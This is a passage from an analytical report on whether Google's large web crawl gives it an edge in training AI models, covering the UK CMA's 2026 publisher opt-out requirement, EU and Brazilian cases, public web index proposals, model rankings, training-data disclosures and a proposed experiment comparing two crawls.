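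The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), imposed on 3 June, requires Google to offer controls over three uses of publishers' pages.

| Google's use of the pages | The publisher's control |
|---|---|
| Training Gemini, and grounding its answers outside search | Google-Extended, which Google must explain more clearly |
| Training the models behind AI Overviews and AI Mode, including fine-tuning | Google says that Google-Extended can cover fine-tuning here too |
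| Grounding AI Overviews and AI Mode | An opt-out that doesn't affect ordinary search results |

The CMA's January proposal did not cover training for the AI features in search. Publishers objected that Google could get around an opt-out from grounding by fine-tuning a model (training an existing model further on a smaller set of text) on the same pages. The CMA added training to the final version.

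This change should close much of the gap that Collins described, but it is unclear what happens to models used for more than one task. Google's assurance to the CMA covered models used exclusively to generate AI answers in search. Google also said that it used some of the models that generate these answers for other tasks, such as ranking.

Most of the requirement was due to take effect on 3 December 2026, six months after publication. Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers exclude individual pages from grounding in search. The requirement applies to publishers anywhere in the world, but only to AI output shown to people in the UK. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google will nevertheless offer the new search controls globally. Google-Extended already works worldwide.

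If many publishers use the training controls, Google will have fewer pages to train on that its competitors lack. The CMA will collect figures on how many publishers use each control, which should make it easier to estimate Google's advantage. Google will have to publish at least a summary of its compliance reports, but it may not have to publish all the figures.

### What Google can keep using

Google does not have to remove pages from models it trained before a publisher opted out. It told the CMA that doing so would not be feasible. This exception should matter less as Google replaces those models, provided it leaves the pages out when training new ones.

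The CMA also prohibits Google from getting around an opt-out by obtaining the same pages another way, such as by paying another company to crawl them. But Google may use open datasets, so if a newspaper opts out and an open corpus contains its old articles, Google can train on those copies. Many publishers opposed this exception, partly because the legal status of some datasets is unclear. The CMA replied that anyone can use open datasets. These datasets may weaken a publisher's control over its work, but they don't give Google an advantage over other developers.

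### Why the CMA did not split Googlebot

The CMA considered making Google run separate crawlers for search and AI. It concluded that this would be about as effective as better controls but much more expensive for both Google and websites.

Supporters of a split had pointed out that Google already runs many crawlers. The CMA answered that the others make far fewer requests than Googlebot, which accounted for about half of all crawler requests in May 2025. Google's image crawler made 3.3%, and its remaining crawlers together made 4.3%. Microsoft, which also runs a mixed-use crawler, agreed that requiring a split would be disproportionate.

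Many publishers thought it would be easier to trust that Google was respecting their choices if it used separate crawlers for search and AI. The CMA disagreed, because Google could still pass pages from its search crawler to its AI teams, and somebody would have to check that it didn't. This is true, but publishers could at least block a separate AI crawler with a firewall, instead of relying entirely on Google's word.

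Independent checks are therefore especially important, but the CMA weakened them. In January, it proposed that an outside expert test whether Google's controls worked before routine reporting began. It dropped this from the final version and accepted reports from Google instead, every six months in the first year and then usually once a year. The CMA can still demand evidence or appoint an expert if it suspects a problem.

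### Objections from Google and publishers

Google argued that the proposals could "place Google under heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals". OpenAI, for example, doesn't have to explain to the CMA how it uses publishers' pages. But publishers can block OpenAI's crawler without losing visitors from Google, so they have some control over OpenAI that they lack over Google. The extra rules partly make up for that lack of control. Google had a stronger case on disclosure, and the CMA agreed that Google doesn't have to reveal trade secrets or publish accuracy figures for its AI answers.

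Google also opposed separate controls for training and grounding outside search. It said publishers could then get visitors from AI answers while withholding the text that makes those answers possible. The CMA did not require separate controls there, so one control still covers both uses, which may help Google keep some of its access.

Publishers' main problem with an opt-out is that it doesn't get them paid. Some argued that they had allowed Google to crawl their sites only so that it could show and link to them in search results, and that Google should ask permission before using the pages for AI. Others said AI Overviews had become so prominent that opting out would do them too much harm. The CMA expects the controls to improve publishers' bargaining position, and says it will bring forward further measures if they don't.

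The CMA expects opt-outs to have little effect on the quality of Google's AI features, because Google has a very large index and can pay for content it needs. If so, Google can do without many of the withheld pages, but a competitor with a smaller collection might struggle more to replace them.

### The European Union and Brazil

The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into whether Google had abused its dominance in how it uses online content for AI. The Commission is concerned that publishers can't refuse to have their pages used in AI Overviews and AI Mode without risking their search traffic, and that Google trains its models on YouTube videos while its terms prevent competitors from doing the same. The US and UK orders do not cover YouTube, which is probably a more lasting advantage than Google's web crawl. The Commission has no legal deadline for finishing the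 investigation, which the CMA still described as under way in its June 2026 decision.

The EU's Digital Markets Act also requires Google to share search data with competing search engines, including queries, clicks and rankings. In January 2026, the Commission began proceedings to set out how Google should do this and whether AI chatbots could qualify for the data. Google has appealed against the resulting order and complained that it would have to share people's private search history "without sufficient anonymization" (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). An appeal doesn't suspend a Commission decision unless the EU's courts order a suspension.

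Like the search data in the US case, this data would be more useful for deciding what to crawl than as training text.

According to Cooper's *The Case for a Neutral Web Index*, Brazil's competition tribunal concluded in April 2026 that a formal proceeding was needed to investigate Google for possible abuse of a dominant position. The EU and Brazilian cases could eventually affect publishers' ability to refuse Google or charge it.

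### Proposals for a public index

Cooper thinks much crawling is unnecessary because so many companies fetch the same pages. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, has found that bots account for 65% of its most expensive traffic. Cooper proposes a neutral web index that most bots would use instead of visiting each site. Publishers would register their sites and say who could use their pages and on what terms. They could then allow direct access only to people and to software that browses like a person.

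The index could also verify which company a bot belonged to, collect payments and record when pages had changed. A new AI developer would get much of what helps Google crawl well, including up-to-date addresses and permission from publishers. Some of the cost of finding and fetching pages would be shared.

A single index could itself become a monopoly, so Cooper wants regulators to oversee access, prices and performance. She also asks whether competition remedies could help reduce duplicate crawling, and points to the US order on Google's index. That order could provide a starting list of web addresses, but the court or its technical committee would have to let competitors share the data.

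A smaller project, the Open Web Index, already exists. Fourteen European research and computing centres began building it in 2022 with €8.5 million from the EU, and opened a pilot version to outside users in 2025. The grant is enough for a useful public resource but not for a crawl on Google's scale, since it is only about a twentieth of what Google told the CMA a second crawler would cost in a single year.

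An open index would help a model builder most if it included the text of pages, because with only words and addresses the builder would have to fetch every page again. Common Crawl already provides text for free, so a public index would also need to reach more pages or get better permissions. Sites that block Common Crawl's crawler might block a public one too, unless its operator paid them or reduced the load on their servers. The index could not include YouTube videos, private archives or Google's search logs without their owners' agreement. If it covered most of the open web, a newcomer could start with nearly the same public pages as an established developer, except those whose publishers refused or charged more than the newcomer could afford.

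## Whether owners of large crawls build better models

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, which had no search engine when they began training models, hold the first two places in a widely followed ranking, and Google is a close third. If a large crawl decided who could build the best models, Google would be well ahead of every competitor and Microsoft would probably be near the top too. Search companies in China, Russia and South Korea have also used other companies' models or parts of them. These results are evidence against the strongest claims about crawling, but they are weak evidence about smaller benefits, because the companies also differ in computing power, staff and strategy.

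### Google's place in the rankings

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each make up a quarter of the score.

| Company | Established search engine | Best model on the index | Score, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| OpenAI | No | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
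| Google | Yes | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 |
| Meta | No | Outside the top ten | 51 or less |
| MiniMax | No | MiniMax-M4 | 47 |

Google's score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The scores for Anthropic and MiniMax, and the limit for Meta, come from Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site.

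Google's ranking among AI developers has changed too quickly for its crawl to explain the changes, since it had the largest crawl throughout. *Gemini Takes the Lead* describes Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reaching first place in early 2026. By 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.AI. Google was first again on 28 October and third three weeks later.

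The low point in September was partly due to timing. Google had released four of its small, cheap Flash models since May but not the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had promised for June, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Google then released Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 23 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

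Models' relative scores also depend on the choice of tests and how they are weighted. Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 in September. A month later, Artificial Analysis replaced several tests and changed the weights, and the two models scored 50 and 57.

Ordinary users rank Google's models higher. On Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, Google held the top three places from 16 to 22 November. Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site. But the gap was small. Google's leading model was rated 1,527 and Claude 1,503, so voters would prefer Google's answer about 53% of the time.

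Google's extra pages probably include many obscure ones, so its crawl should help most with little-known facts. One part of the index, AA-Omniscience, tests factual knowledge and how often a model avoids making things up. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led it in late October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). By 17 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy and GPT-6.2 Astra the second highest, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). This is the most relevant result in the rankings, and it shows no sign of a lasting lead for Google. It isn't conclusive, because larger models also tend to recall more facts and these companies don't publish their models' sizes.

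### Microsoft's own models

Microsoft owns Bing, but for years its Copilot chatbot relied on OpenAI's models. Microsoft has only recently begun to train large models of its own, so its long experience of crawling the web did not make it an early leader.

Microsoft's newer models are much more competitive. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) puts MAI Code 2 at 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, for about 40% of the price. This is a sales announcement, and coding is a poor test of a web crawl because any developer can easily download public code.

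In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a better comparison, in which developers would publish their models' log-perplexity. Log-perplexity is the same kind of measure as the loss in a scaling law, so lower is better. Developers can measure it right after pre-training, before the later stages that strongly affect scores on most benchmarks.

Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, reports that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, where lower is better. That is close to the score of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a newer model. Microsoft and OpenAI use the same tokenizer, so their figures are directly comparable. OpenAI's newer model typically gives the right token about 6% more probability than MAI-2 Base does.

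Microsoft's previous model, MAI-1 Base, scored 0.878, so the company improved by 0.059 in one generation. Under the scaling laws discussed earlier, having 1.76 times as much text brings an improvement of only 0.006 to 0.012. The comparison is rough because those estimates are for different test text, but it suggests that a crawling lead like Google's over OpenAI helps much less than one generation of other improvements.

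Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, also told employees that MAI-2 beat the model behind GPT-5.6 with about a quarter of the training computation. Better data could be part of the reason, but so could newer training methods, since Microsoft started later.

### Search companies in China, Russia and South Korea

Baidu runs China's best-known search engine, but other Chinese companies have stronger models. MiniMax-M4 was the highest-ranked Chinese model on the Intelligence Index in early December, with a score of 47. The leading Chinese model on Arena, in 22nd place, was Kimi K3 from Moonshot, a start-up with no search engine. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max was 26th.

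Moonshot had done even better in July, when Kimi K3 scored 57 and came third on the Intelligence Index. That put it two points behind OpenAI's best model and one point ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Moonshot's success is some evidence that a company can do without a search crawl. Alibaba's success doesn't show this, because Alibaba owns Shenma, a search engine for mobile phones.

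Several search companies have used open-weight models, which anyone can download. In February 2025, Baidu announced that it would add DeepSeek's R1 to its search engine, although it had its own Ernie models. Two months later, Microsoft released a version of R1 that it had trained further. Neither company relied on DeepSeek for all its AI, but both found a use for a model built by a company with no search engine.

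Yandex, Russia's largest search company, said in 2025 that it had used the weights of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 as the starting point for training YandexGPT 5 Pro. Yandex must have one of the best collections of Russian web pages, yet it chose to build on Alibaba's model rather than train one from scratch. It then trained the model on its own data, so its crawl may still have improved the model's Russian. Sanctions also make it hard for Russian companies to buy AI chips, which gives them a strong reason to reuse an existing model.

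South Korea's government has been running a contest to develop a Korean base model without relying on foreign ones. In January 2026, it eliminated Naver, which runs the country's leading search engine, for using an image-processing component from Qwen, although Naver had scored well enough to continue. LG's AI laboratory, which has no search engine, came first in that round. Naver's elimination doesn't show that it lacked Korean text, since the dispute was about the image component, but LG's result suggests that owning the main Korean search engine was not decisive.

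### What developers say about their data

*What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pre-training from one release to the next, distinguishes six main ways to get data. A developer can use public datasets, crawl the web, collect data through its own products, buy licences, pay people to write or label material, or generate text with a model.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all train their models on a mix of web data and other sources. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, published in November 2025, lists public datasets, crawled pages, licensed data, user data and synthetic text. Anthropic gave a similar list for Claude Opus 4.5 that month. OpenAI's document for GPT-5 mentions public internet data, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers. None of the three companies says how much text came from each source, so their lists can't show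 whether Google relies on crawling more than the others do.

Some developers give the total amount of text.

| Model | Developer | Tokens used in pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | DeepSeek | 14.8 trillion |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Moonshot | 15.5 trillion |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (2026) | Microsoft | 30 trillion |
| Qwen3 (2025) | Alibaba | 36 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | Meta | About 40 trillion |

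Meta used more tokens than Microsoft despite having no search engine. Token totals are only a rough guide to how much distinct text each company had, because developers may count repeated or synthetic text, and Meta's total includes images and video.

Microsoft has disclosed much more than most firms. Microsoft AI (2026) says in its technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 that people wrote the pre-training text, which came from public and licensed sources, including web pages and code from GitHub. A second stage added 3.55 trillion tokens, and more than half of the text across both stages was code, according to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*.

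The report also suggests that a developer may use only a small part of a huge crawl. Live in the Future's *Microsoft Told Enterprise Buyers Its New AI Was Trained on ‘Clean Data.’* cites the report as showing that Microsoft started with 1.2 trillion scraped web pages and also took 24.2 billion deduplicated pages from Common Crawl.

If more than half of Microsoft's 33.55 trillion tokens were code, at most about 17 trillion were not. At 1,000 tokens a page, that would be 17 billion pages, or 1.4% of the 1.2 trillion. The Common Crawl pages alone would contain about 24 trillion tokens at that length, more than all the non-code text Microsoft used. Microsoft therefore didn't need Bing's crawl to reach its total, though Bing may have let it choose better pages. Microsoft also wanted pages from Common Crawl even though it has its own search engine.

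Microsoft describes its text as clean and appropriately licensed. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, concluded from the technical report that Microsoft had nonetheless trained on an unlicensed copy of the web. Kili Technology, which sells data for AI training, points out that Microsoft names all its software tools but none of its data suppliers. One of those tools was Qwen, which helped remove duplicates and judge the quality of code. Microsoft trained its own model from scratch, without starting from Qwen's weights or learning from other companies' models, according to Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine*.

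### Training summaries under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. Under the European Commission's template, developers list their crawlers' names and purposes, the dates of collection, and the kinds of sites visited. Large companies must also list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by how much content each supplied.

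Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Data Summary* names Bingbot as the crawler and lists search indexing among its purposes, which confirms that Microsoft uses pages from its search crawler in training. The summary doesn't name the companies that supplied private datasets, because those deals are "bound by confidentiality terms and conditions".

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) proposes a way to score developers' public summaries of their training data. For crawled data, it checks whether the developer gives exact dates for each crawler and describes the regions and languages the pages came from. Summaries with these details would help show whether search companies have an advantage in small languages.

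Even a complete summary would omit most of the information needed to measure a crawl's value. The template only requires developers to give the amount of text as a broad range, and the highest range is anything above 10 trillion tokens. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 would both be in that range, although Qwen3 was trained on more than twice as much text. Developers also don't have to say how many pages their filters kept or how much of the final corpus came from crawling.

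The lists of domains may turn out to be the most useful part. A researcher could, for example, check how many of the sites on Microsoft's list refuse GPTBot and compare that list with one from OpenAI. That would show which sites only one company had used, but not whether the other had used licensed material or an older copy instead.

### Other differences between the companies

Computing power is the most obvious difference. Huxiu cites an estimate that a leading American developer has computing power equal to 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, more than 36 times DeepSeek's. It also says Chinese companies can't freely buy advanced hardware. If Baidu and DeepSeek both trail OpenAI, a lack of chips is a simpler explanation than a lack of web pages.

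Microsoft puts similar weight on computing. Suleyman's team said in *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), Microsoft AI's transcript of a conference speech, that "intelligence is now a function of compute." Microsoft has an interest in saying this because it sells cloud computing, but it also owns one of the world's largest search indexes and could have emphasised that instead.

Later training stages also affect rankings, and they use data that ordinary crawling doesn't provide. According to Kili Technology, Microsoft turned 102 million proposed code changes on GitHub into 265,617 exercises for training a model to fix software. Microsoft also used more than 5 million science and mathematics questions. A company that does this later training well can overtake one with a better base model, especially on an index that gives heavy weight to coding and long tasks.

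Companies can also benefit from someone else's crawl through distillation, training a model on another model's answers. If a start-up with a small crawl trained on Gemini's answers, its model would gain some of what Gemini learned from Google's pages, so its good results would not show that those pages were useless. Huxiu reports that American companies are now trying harder to prevent distillation and that this has hurt Chinese developers. If so, some earlier comparisons made a large crawl look less important than it was.

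A company's strategy also affects which models it releases. Google spent much of 2026 releasing small models that were cheap to run, which reflects what it wanted to sell more than what it could train. Differences in staff are harder to measure, but researchers often move between these companies and take their knowledge of training methods with them.

### How large an effect the rankings could hide

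The rankings show that owning a large crawl does not guarantee the best model. Google fell to seventh place despite having the largest crawl in the world, and Microsoft depended on another company's models for years. Anthropic ranks first, although ClaudeBot reached fewer pages than Googlebot in both of Cloudflare's counts.

The index scores can't rule out a modest benefit, because the index isn't designed to detect one. Only about 15% of it directly tests what a model knows, with 10% coming from accuracy on AA-Omniscience and about 5% from the knowledge questions in a difficult exam called HLE-Diamond. If Google's extra pages raised its scores on those questions by 10 points, a large improvement, its total would rise by only 1.5 points, less than half the gap between Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2. Readers can't tell from the ranking whether Google would have scored slightly lower, perhaps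 59 or 60, without the extra pages.

OpenAI and Anthropic also run large crawlers, so the comparison doesn't separate companies with a crawl from companies without one. A large crawl might therefore be necessary to reach the top even though having the largest one adds little. Moonshot's third place in July counts somewhat against this, but its crawl may be bigger than people assume, and the company may have learned from other companies' models.

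Also, only a handful of search companies train large models, and each works under different conditions, so one success or failure could change the apparent pattern. If Google took first place again next month, that would be equally weak evidence that its crawl was the reason.

### An experiment with two crawls

The most direct test is to train identical models on text from two crawls, then test them on text that neither has seen. This requires using the same extraction software, filters and amount of computing for both.

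Researchers comparing models trained on a larger and a smaller crawl could apply "the same filters" in two ways, and a thorough experiment would do both. They could keep the best 15 trillion tokens from each crawl, which would test whether the larger crawl provides better pages. They could also keep every page above a fixed quality score, which would produce a larger corpus from the larger crawl and test whether the extra text helps.

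A full-sized version of the experiment would be extremely expensive, but the researchers could shrink both the model and the text to a hundredth of the size. Instead of training a model with 2 trillion parameters on 41 trillion tokens, they would train one with 20 billion parameters on 410 billion tokens. If the two crawls would yield 15 trillion and 26.4 trillion good tokens, the researchers would take random samples of 150 billion and 264 billion. The small model would then repeat its text as often as the large one would, about 2.7 times for the smaller corpus and 1.6 times for the larger. Because both reductions cut the computing by a factor of a hundred, each run would take only a ten-thousandth as much.

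Shrinking the corpus leaves fewer mentions of obscure facts. If 100 pages in the full crawl explain how to repair a certain gear hub, a 1% sample will contain about one of them, and the model may not learn the repair from a single mention. The researchers could avoid this problem by keeping every page on a few chosen subjects, such as bicycle repair or Portuguese law, and testing the models on those.

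The difference in loss might be as small as 0.006, so they would also have to repeat each run with different random starting weights to check that the result was not chance. Running the experiment at several model sizes would show whether the benefit grows or shrinks as models get larger.

Researchers could train a third model on the smaller crawl plus licensed articles, PDFs or rewritten text. If it did as well as the model trained on the larger crawl, the cost of those additions would show how much a competitor must pay to catch up.

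Microsoft is well placed to do this because it already has pages from both Bing and Common Crawl, and its technical report says it wants to be able to test every decision, including by removing one ingredient at a time. Google could also train a model without the pages from sites that refuse GPTBot. Comparing that model with one trained on its full crawl would measure what Google gains from being allowed onto more sites, separately from what it gains by crawling more.
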